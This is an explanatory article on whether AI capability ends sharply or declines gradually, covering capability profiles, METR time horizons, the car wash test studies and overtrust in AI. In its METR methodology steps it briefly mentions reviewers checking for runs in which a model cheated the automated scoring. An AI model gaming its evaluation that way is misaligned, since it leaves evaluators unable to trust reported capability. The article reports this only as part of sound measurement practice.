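# Sudden and gradual limits of AI capability, and why people trust AI past them

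## What a capability profile is, and what makes a limit sharp or gradual

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do some tasks well and fail at others. The most widely used are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. As tasks get harder, a system's success rate may collapse over a small increase in difficulty, or its errors may gradually become more common. Users may not notice, and they often keep relying on a system past the point where it works. Research on these questions comes from computer science, psychological testing and older work on autopilots and factory controls, and these fields don't always use the same terms.

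### Capability profiles

A capability profile records how often a system succeeds at each kind of task, or how far up a scale of difficulty it succeeds. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, illustrate its use with a high jumper. A coach can't predict the athlete's next jump just from knowing that they cleared 85% of all attempts, because that figure depends on how high the bars were. If the coach knows that the athlete clears two metres and reliably fails above it, it is easy to predict that they will fail at three. Adding the athlete's levels in the long jump, the shot put and the 100 metres gives a profile.

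The same team profiled six language models from Google and OpenAI. They gathered 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks (standard test sets), and two language models, one of them among the six, rated from 0 to 5 how much each question demanded of abilities such as memory, language and planning. A statistical model then estimated the level of each ability that best explained which questions a system got right. The six profiles had nearly the same shape, strongest on factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest on planning and on reasoning about objects and actions. The gaps between abilities were wider than the gaps between models. The raw scores show a similar but smaller difference. Nearly all the questions drew on factual knowledge, and the models got 59% of those right, compared with 46% of the questions that required keeping track of objects. The estimate for that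 weakest ability is also the hardest to separate from the others, so it is less certain how weak the models are there than that they are weak.

### How steeply success falls

A profile of this kind marks where each ability runs out. It leaves open how fast success falls away there, and Prunty and colleagues in fact fixed the steepness at a single value, because answers from one system couldn't pin it down. The usual description of the fall is a curve with two settings:

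P = 1 / (1 + exp(k(d − m)))

P is the probability that the system succeeds, and d is the difficulty of the task. The midpoint m is the difficulty at which the system succeeds half the time, and k is the steepness. When d is far below m, the exponential term is close to zero and P is close to 1. When d is far above m, the term is very large and P is close to 0. The steepness sets the width of the range in between, with P falling from 90% to 10% as difficulty increases by about 4.4/k.

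| Difficulty relative to the midpoint (d − m) | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| −1 | 62% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 38% | 27% | 0.7% |
| +2 | 27% | 12% | under 0.1% |

With k at 0.5, the decline is gradual. The system fails more than a quarter of the tasks two steps below its midpoint and succeeds on more than a quarter of those two steps above it. With k at 5, the limit is sharp, because success is nearly certain one step below the midpoint and nearly absent one step above it. No particular value of k separates gradual limits from sharp ones. As k grows without limit, the curve approaches a vertical step, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) explain for the same formula in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*.

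The formula comes from item response theory, the branch of psychological testing that places question difficulty and test-taker ability on one scale. Examiners usually plot how candidates of increasing ability do on a single question. For AI, it is often more useful to plot how a single system does as the questions get harder. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) calls the result an agent characteristic curve.

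METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits this curve to software work, measuring difficulty as the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs. The midpoint is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, called the 50% time horizon. The steeper the curve, the less tasks must shorten before the system is dependable. The 80% time horizon equals the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/4) to the power 1/k, where k is the steepness, so it is half as long when k is 2 and a sixteenth as long when k is 0.5. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model with the longest horizon at the time. It puts the 50% horizon near twelve hours and the 80% horizon at a little over one hour, which means the model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer.

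But a measured k depends on the scale used for task length. If success drops from 80% to 20% between one-hour and sixteen-hour tasks, the curve looks like a cliff on an axis marked in weeks and like a slope of k = 1 on METR's logarithmic axis. It also depends on how the system does on the easiest tasks. A few failures on tasks under 15 minutes had flattened Opus 4.6's whole fitted curve. When METR replaced those failures with successes, the curve became much steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled, but the 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one.

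The shape of a curve also depends on which tasks are grouped under it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. So a smooth curve can show a success rate near one half even when the agent always or never completes many of the individual tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses the slope of a curve to indicate how well the chosen scale of difficulty predicts success, and finds moderate slopes for some curves and flatter ones for others. A flat curve may therefore mean that the system's success rate declines gradually as tasks get harder, or that the researchers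 chose a poor scale of difficulty.

### Jagged and cliff-like

"Jagged" and "cliff" describe different things, though people often use them interchangeably. "Jagged" describes where the boundary between success and failure runs across different kinds of task. A jagged system is strong on some tasks that people find hard and weak on some that people find easy. "Cliff" describes how abruptly success falls when a task crosses the boundary, wherever the boundary lies.

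A tutoring program that handles university mathematics but stumbles over bus timetables is jagged, whether its errors rise suddenly or gradually. If its work in both subjects is nearly flawless up to a certain level in each and nearly worthless just above it, the program also has cliffs. If errors in both mount slowly, it has none. Another program might match an ordinary fifteen-year-old in every subject yet fail abruptly in each, so it would have cliffs without being jagged. An actual fifteen-year-old whose marks fall gradually as the exams get harder shows neither pattern.

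*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, counts a capability profile as smooth when its peaks and dips follow the typical human pattern, and it proposes an index that condenses the departure from that pattern into one number. In its worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above the average in the mathematics and 0.47 above it on the puzzles. The example is rough because the comparison group consists of experts for the mathematics but not for the puzzles. These figures don't measure whether a limit is sharp or gradual.

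The roboticist Hans Moravec made this observation in 1988, before the word was in use. He noted that computers had reached adult level on intelligence tests and at checkers fairly easily, but could not match the perception and movement of a one-year-old. In *The Universal Robot* he traced the surprise to the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Their reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

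The term "jagged" was introduced in a September 2023 working paper on how management consultants perform with AI, later published in a journal as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). In the working paper, the "jagged technological frontier" separated tasks that AI does easily from tasks of seemingly similar difficulty that are beyond its ability. The journal version separates tasks where AI help improves a worker's result from tasks where it makes the result worse, so the frontier now depends on how people perform with AI rather than on what AI can do alone.

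Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher of OpenAI, applied the word "jagged" to intelligence in a July 2024 post headed "Jagged Intelligence", about models that solve complex mathematics and then give the wrong answer on whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The Indian Express quotes him contrasting this with the human brain, where many abilities improve together from birth to adulthood. O'Toole (2026) recounts the response to the post in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants paper, replied within minutes with a link to that paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase before.

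### The directions in which a cliff may lie

A cliff is a sharp fall in success as some feature of the task or the system changes. The obvious feature is difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on rule-bound problems at rising levels of complexity. Success was fairly stable at the two lowest levels, partial failures became common at the third and fourth, and from the fifth upwards the output was often invalid or incomplete. The paper's conclusion is that success drops rapidly past a threshold, but a decline spread over two intermediate levels could also fit a moderate k. *REASONING GYM* (2025) uses "difficulty cliff" for falls between an easy and a hard setting of the same tasks. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the four steepest ranged from 25.6% in algorithms to 71.9% in code. These falls are large, but two settings are too few to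 show whether success fell steadily or abruptly between them.

Length is another direction, and it can mean the length of the work, which METR measures, or the length of the text that the model has to read. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives one of the clearer cases of the second kind. As the input grew from 40% to 50% of the maximum length, the score on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1 fell from 0.56 to 0.30, and it did not recover at greater lengths. The fall is abrupt, but it starts from a mediocre score, so it is much smaller than a fall from near certainty to near zero.

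Wording has no natural scale. Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, The Indian Express reported. The question looks like many ordinary ones about short trips, but one detail, that the car has to get there too, reverses the answer.

Cliffs and jaggedness are easiest to confuse when tasks differ by subject. METR finds different time horizons in different fields and expects the spread over all economically valuable work to cover several orders of magnitude. But subjects have no natural order, so a drop between software and, say, bookkeeping has no steepness in the formula's sense. Calling it a cliff mostly restates that the profile is jagged.

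The last direction is the size of the model or the amount of its training, which means comparing systems, or stages of one system, instead of tasks. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the ability to do arithmetic from a few worked examples appeared suddenly at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that step-by-step reasoning appeared at 100 billion. General skill at predicting text improved smoothly over the same growth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that if an ability can appear after a little more training, tests on a half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or come from the way the tests are scored.

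### Overtrust and distrust

Overtrust is relying on a system where its real success rate does not justify it. Distrust is the opposite error, rejecting a system that would have succeeded. Both terms come from research on automation. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. They distinguish the attitude from the act of relying, since an operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on. With AI, the act usually matters more, because an error that a user passes on has the same effect whether or not the user doubted it. Lee and See give examples of both overtrust and distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course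 for 24 hours and ran aground, and operators in some paper mills refused to use automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who gives a jagged system one general level of trust will trust it too much on its weak tasks and too little on its strong ones. Morris and colleagues expect users to overestimate a system's weakest abilities after seeing its best. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy describes the reverse, where people who saw a free version of ChatGPT make silly mistakes now judge much stronger models by them. Both errors can occur even when capability declines gradually. For example, a user who assumes 95% success at a point on the curve where the actual rate is 70% trusts the system too much.

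Some researchers hold that AI capability drops suddenly at its limits. Others hold that it declines gradually and only appears to drop suddenly because of how it is measured. A third view is that the shape of the decline matters less than whether users can see where the limit is. The evidence is divided on five questions: how sharp measured limits are, how people extrapolate from what they have seen AI do, whether AI systems detect their own blind spots (tasks on which they fail without any sign of failing), what uneven ability means for AI that improves AI, and what tests can find.

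## The view that AI capability ends in cliffs

If a system's errors gradually become more common as tasks get harder, users notice them and start to check its answers. People who expect cliffs worry about a system that makes no errors until it reaches its limit. Its users get no warning, and its clean record encourages them to try harder tasks.

### How a clean record misleads

Suppose two systems both follow the curve from item response theory, with the midpoint m at difficulty 7. One has a steepness k of 1 and the other a steepness of 10. A tester gives each system 20 tasks at each of the difficulties 3, 4, 5 and 6.

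| Difficulty | Expected failures in 20 tasks, k = 1 | Expected failures in 20 tasks, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| All 80 tasks | 9.1 | under 0.001 |

The system with k = 1 fails about nine of the 80 tasks, and the one with k = 10 almost certainly passes them all. At difficulty 8, however, the k = 1 system succeeds 27% of the time and the k = 10 system about once in 22,000 attempts. Anyone who used the test results to choose a system for a task at that difficulty would therefore pick the one far less likely to succeed.

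Most of the nine failures fall at difficulty 6 and hardly any at 3, so the tester can fit a curve, place its midpoint near 7 and expect trouble at 8. The tester can't do this with the perfect record, because too many curves fit it. For example, a system with k = 1 and a midpoint of 12 would also pass all 80 tasks more than nine times out of ten, and it would succeed on 98% of the tasks at difficulty 8. Adding tasks at the same four difficulties would hardly help the tester distinguish this system from the one with the cliff, which fails only one task in 22,000 even at difficulty 6.

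Testers face the problem in this example only if something makes real AI systems fail that abruptly, and researchers have suggested several possible causes.

### A cue that usually works

A language model can pick up a cue that goes with the right answer in nearly every question of a certain type. The model looks competent until a task in which the cue points to a wrong answer, and then it fails. In the best-known example, the cue is a short distance. In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away in order to wash a car. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, as *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts. As in Weeraman's question about the repair shop, walking is wrong because the car has to get there too.

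*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich) gave 53 models a forced choice between "drive" and "walk" and asked for their reasoning. On a single try, 42 of them chose to walk. Wunderlich then ran each model ten times. Five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), 33 were never right, and the other 15 gave mixed answers. Most models always passed or always failed, as one would expect if each had either got past the cue or not. Some of the correct answers came from bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar chose to drive because walking burns calories, which people replace with food that takes energy to produce. In all ten repeat runs it made the same argument but chose to walk. The cue misleads some people too. Of 10,000 who answered the same forced choice, 71.5% chose to drive, about the same as GPT-5's seven out of ten.

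A correct answer doesn't prove that a model took the car into account, because a model that always recommends driving would also get it right. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares questions where a hidden requirement applies with questions where it doesn't. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk, so a model that takes the car into account should change its answer.

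Their first experiment used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the team could read off the exact probabilities of "walk" and "drive". They varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. In all seven models, the preference for walking faded with distance in the same way for both trips, and the car wash only shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount. If the need for the car had settled the matter, the models would have favoured driving to the car wash equally at every distance. For six models the shift was too small at short distances, so they favoured walking to the car wash until somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got the car wash right because it barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

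This fits poorly with the idea of a cliff, because the preference inside the model changes smoothly. But the user sees only the answer, which goes from good advice about coffee to useless advice about the car. At 100 metres, the six failing models' average odds in favour of walking were between about nine to one and about a million to one, so asking again would seldom have exposed the mistake.

In the second experiment, fourteen models answered a wider range of questions, 142 in all, ten times each. Every question had a hidden requirement, and the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. They averaged 61.5% on questions of the car wash type, where some object has to be at the destination, and 82% to 93% on the other types. The team also wrote 19 of the scenarios with a strong, a medium and a weak version of the misleading cue. Accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the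 medium one and 84.3% with the weak one, which looks more like a gradual change than a cliff.

For their third experiment, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a tiny edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp in a question about carrying something. Five people rated every version, and the team kept only the pairs where the edit reversed the raters' choice. Ten models then answered each version seven times. The table shows how often the models chose the cautious option, the one that respects the requirement.

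| | Requirement applies (cautious is right) | Requirement removed (cautious is wrong) | Rank among the ten models on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 10 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | – |

When caution was unnecessary, all ten models chose the cautious option more often than the raters did. This comparison slightly favours the raters, since their own answers decided which pairs stayed in. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the usual kind of test, which includes only questions with the requirement in place, but fourth on both versions together. The older failure was still common on questions of the car wash type, where 47% of GPT-5.4's answers were correct. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model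 chose to drive 46% of the time.

Models can fail at a task even when they know the fact it depends on. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water, and surrounded the impossible part with numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight avoided it less than 30% of the time. Each extra number in a request made models less likely to avoid the trap. When asked about the relevant fact on its own, the models usually knew it. Some noticed the problem partway through the task and carried on anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 86.2% of the cases where it recognised the trap. These rates don't measure how often such failures happen in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept the requests that had made a strong model fail.

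*BrainBench* (2026) is a set of brainteasers on which models averaged 40% when the answer depended on an unstated physical requirement. It attributes the failures to models relying on a default that is usually right. For example, walking is sensible for most short trips, but one of the brainteasers describes a short trip where it isn't. This explanation fits the cliff view well, because a default that is right in 99 cases out of 100 produces 99 good answers that give no sign the hundredth will be wrong.

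Some fixes for the problem are just as fragile. A prompt that makes the model state its goal before answering gave 100% accuracy on the car wash question when used alone, but *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instructions gave 0% to 30% inside the longer prompt of a working product. Li and colleagues tested four models with three prompts meant to bring out hidden requirements, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved how well the answers tracked the requirement. One reason, shown in their GPT-5.4 results, is that a prompt to list the necessary conditions made the model more cautious when it didn't need to be.

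Most newer models now pass the original question. Wunderlich's company, Opper, has since asked small groups of models the same question. In one round, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 chose to drive, and GPT-5.5 chose to walk. In another, all six models chose to drive, including GPT-5.4. In a third, only Kimi K2.5 recommended walking, and GPT-5.2, which had failed all ten of its runs in February, chose to drive. Each round took only one answer from each model, and six of the 11 models that passed Wunderlich's first run failed at least once in the next ten. The models may also have seen the question before. Sonar Pro's answer in the unanimous round mentioned the "car wash test" and listed models that had passed it. GPT-5.4 answered the car wash question correctly in that round but still missed about half of Li and colleagues' less famous questions, so a correct answer to the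 car wash question is weak evidence that a model avoids this type of failure.

### Gaps in training

A model may also fail on easy tasks if its training data almost never contained them. Bhatia (2026) demonstrates this in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* with the 15 puzzle, where the cause of failure is easy to see. The puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one gap, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Bhatia wrote out the solutions to a million randomly scrambled boards as strings of symbols and trained a small language model to continue them. The model then solved 99.9% of random boards it had never seen. There are over ten trillion possible boards, so it can't have memorised them.

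Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also lost when the board was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence didn't reveal the errors.

The reason is that random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is 20 moves or fewer from the solution. The million training boards would on average have contained less than one that easy, and Bhatia's test on 3,000 random boards had about a one in a thousand chance of including one. A test drawn from the same source as the training data will therefore have the same gaps. Each training solution passes through a nearly solved board, but only at the end of a long series of moves. In Bhatia's results, the model also reverses the usual human pattern, playing almost perfectly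 on hard boards and failing on easy ones.

It's less clear how far this applies to large models, whose training covers far more. They may have fewer such gaps, but the breadth of their training also makes the remaining ones harder to predict. For example, amateurs beat a superhuman Go program with a strategy that rarely came up in its training.

### One missing step

Many tasks consist of steps that all have to succeed. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a 10-step task 60% of the time and a 20-step task 36% of the time, so its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. But if one step requires something the system can't do at all, it always fails the task. Two tasks that look alike can then lie on opposite sides of a cliff because only one of them includes such a step.

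The same arithmetic works in the other direction, so a small improvement can open up a whole kind of work. In *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick described models that were superhuman at some medical diagnosis and very good at hard mathematics, but bad at fairly simple visual puzzles and at running a vending machine. He advised following the bottlenecks and paying less attention to benchmark scores. He gave the example of slide decks, which models suddenly became good at making once Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro could supply the pictures.

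A system can also fail because it skips a step. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer work, identifies the main limitation of each model it tested. Claude Sonnet 5's was failing to open image files. It skipped the images on 92 tasks and failed 76 checks that depended on them. When it did open an image, it copied the contents correctly 76.6% of the time. An average score would combine tasks where the model opened the images with tasks where it didn't, and wouldn't accurately describe its performance on either kind.

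### Hard limits

The sharpest drops come from limits that somebody set. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context length, and it sees nothing beyond that. A model without web access can't report this morning's exchange rate, however well it reasons. Developers also cap the number of steps an agent may take. In *CLASHarness* the cap was 20 steps a round, and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached it in 244 rounds, 40.7% of the total. Its median round took 19 steps, so the cap fell in the middle of its normal range of work. Kimi K3 often ran out of steps before it had saved anything. It wrote no files in 128 rounds, so 437 checks of its work had nothing to examine, though it did well on the checks that could be run.

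These are the clearest examples of cliffs, and a score that ignores them may reflect the test conditions rather than the model's ability. Some critics have said this about the collapse of reasoning models on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with many disks. Hard limits are also the easiest to deal with, since a user can look up a context length or step cap in advance and often raise it. But problems can start before a hard limit is reached. In the long-context results, accuracy dropped well before the input reached the maximum length.

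### A network that learned part of its task

It is hard to explain why a large language model fails on one input and not on a neighbouring one, because nobody knows exactly which intermediate results the task requires. Tsiokos (2026) avoided this problem in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* by inventing a game with two layers of rules, both known exactly.

In each round, weights from four records go into five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer uses only the first slot's total, which counts as low, middle or high. A high total switches a hidden setting on, a low total switches it off, and a middle total leaves it unchanged. In the next round, a low total is twice as likely as a high one if the setting is off, and half as likely if it is on. To predict these odds, a network needs both the current total and information from earlier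 rounds.

Tsiokos trained small networks of about 40,000 parameters only on the prediction, without giving them the slot totals. In ordinary games their average error was below 0.0003 bits, more than thirty times better than the study's pass mark. Tsiokos then built games in which a high or low total is followed by up to eight middle ones, so the network has to keep track of the setting. In these games the worst error was about 0.25, on a measure with a pass mark of 0.02. The correct odds for "on" and "off" differ by 0.25, so in the worst cases the network was about as wrong as if it had the setting backwards.

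Tsiokos also checked all 24,435 possible sets of slot totals. Three networks trained from different random starting points misclassified 58, 328 and 87 of them. Nearly all of these (57, 289 and 87) had a first-slot total at or right next to one of the two cutoffs, where moving a twelfth of a unit can change the category. This is good evidence that failures can cluster in a narrow band that an average hides. It isn't a cliff in the strict sense, because the networks classified most of the 930 sets in that band correctly, with error rates of roughly 6%, 31% and 9%.

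The advantage of the game is that Tsiokos could look for the causes one at a time:

- **What the network learned.** A simple classifier could read the first-slot total from the network's internal state on 97% to 98% of boards. For the four slots that the prediction doesn't need, its accuracy fell during training, from about 30% to between 5% and 10%.
- **Whether the result reached the prediction.** Some networks also learned to output the totals, but on a separate branch. When Tsiokos connected that branch to the prediction, misread boards fell from 331, 725 and 637 in the three runs to 117, 43 and 39.
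- **The form it arrived in.** Networks that received the exact totals with a separate input for every possible value misread 0, 0 and 2 boards. When the same totals arrived as fractions, the networks misread 317, 121 and 10.
- **Whether it survived more training.** A network that computed every total correctly lost much of this after one more training step on the prediction alone. Out of 1,555 short sequences, 393, 5 and 518 were still right.

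Even networks with the exact totals sometimes failed the study's tests, and Tsiokos could not explain 19 of the 42 failing games examined in detail. The networks are very small by current standards, and the study covers one game with three runs per condition. The study does establish that a system can have the information it needs and still fail, because the information never reaches the answer or reaches it in a poor form. This resembles the language models that recommend walking to the car wash even though they have the information that the car has to be there.

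### Gaps in the newest models

In December 2025, Mollick could still point to plain failures, such as on simple visual puzzles. By November 2026, he had tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public release and called it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer (Mollick 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). He wrote that some gaps remained, but that the jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which made it harder to describe.

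In one of Mollick's tests, a single prompt was enough for Fable to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console with six games, although he knew of no public instructions for doing so. He also asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The result covered all 35 major works on the list, and Mollick found no major errors when he checked it himself and with other AI systems. But the first version was accurate and dull, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable also wrote confident explanations of the poems that didn't take into account what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem in a few minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

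Gaps like these are hard to describe as cliffs, because a dull course website is not a failed task. Mollick wasn't sure whether the fault lay in the model, in his instructions or in a difference of taste. Like the car wash answers, though, these gaps come without warning. Mollick's evidence is also thin in places. He asked Fable to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and was impressed by the plan, but he stopped before testing whether it could run the business. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstrations convincing but took them on trust, because the model was too expensive for him to try.

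Recent models still make errors of the older kind. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs engineering problems with near-copies that contain a flaw and have no valid solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 29 of 30 sound problems but rejected only 22 of the 30 flawed copies. On one set of problems, Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 together accepted 12 flawed ones. In all 12 cases the model had noted the flaw, and in 11 its answer fitted a solvable reading of the problem.

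## The view that capability declines gradually

The failures in the previous section are memorable partly because people, such as Wu and colleagues, went looking for them. Researchers who think capability declines gradually usually start from a large set of tasks, sort them by difficulty and count how often a system succeeds at each level. They find a wide middle range of tasks that it completes some of the time, between those it nearly always completes and those it nearly always fails. Users working in that range therefore get a warning that they would not get if capability dropped suddenly.

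### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of this evidence comes from the time horizons that METR measures. It works in these steps:

1. It collects software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score automatically. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
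3. It connects the AI model to software tools and starts six independent runs of each task. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring.
4. It counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, sets the pass mark at human performance.
5. It fits a curve for the success rate against the logarithm of task length, and reads off the lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%.

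If t is the length of a task, h the 50% horizon and k the steepness, the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

This is the item response curve from earlier, with the logarithm of the task length t as the difficulty. Doubling t multiplies the odds of failure by 2^k.

### What the gap between 50% and 80% shows

If capability dropped suddenly on this scale, the 50% and 80% horizons would be nearly equal. The table shows how the gap between them depends on how steeply capability declines.

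| Steepness k | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | How much longer a task must get for success to fall from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about a tenth | about 1,500 times |
| 1 | a quarter | 81 times |
| 5 | about three quarters | 2.4 times |

In early 2025 the best model METR had tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Those horizons give a k of almost exactly 1, so its success rate would fall from 90% on tasks of just under seven minutes to 10% on tasks of about nine hours. Claude Opus 4.6 has a wider gap between the two horizons, which gives a k of about 0.6, although part of that gentle slope comes from a few failures on very short tasks.

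The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold. Part of the flatness in METR's curves may come from this uneven scale.

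### The newest horizons and METR's cautions

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added that model to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on just five of those. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under three hours to over twelve.

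Horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR went from its original 170 tasks to the present 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is better established than any single horizon.

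METR also cautions that a horizon is not the length of time an AI can work alone, or the share of a job it can do. The people it times are new to each task, so they are more like new hires or freelancers than experts on a familiar project. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and it found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when the scoring is automatic.

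METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

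### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for gradual decline in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose that an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through many actions of its own, has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

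success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task, and h is the half-life, which equals the 50% horizon. The longest task the agent completes with probability p is h × log₂(1/p). For a half-life of 8 hours and a success rate of 80%, that is 8 × 0.322, or about 2.6 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task, with a half-life of 8 hours |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 7 minutes |
| 90% | about 1 hour 13 minutes |
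| 80% | about 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 25% | 16 hours |

An agent with an even chance of finishing a day's work therefore has a 99% chance of success only on jobs of a few minutes. It has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days. The reasoning is the same as for the 10-step and 20-step tasks in the previous section, and Ord infers from it that agents aren't very good at recovering from their mistakes.

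Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents. Overall, they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one adjustable setting instead of two. Ord judged the fit by eye and called for a formal comparison. The curves predict an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which is within the margin of error.

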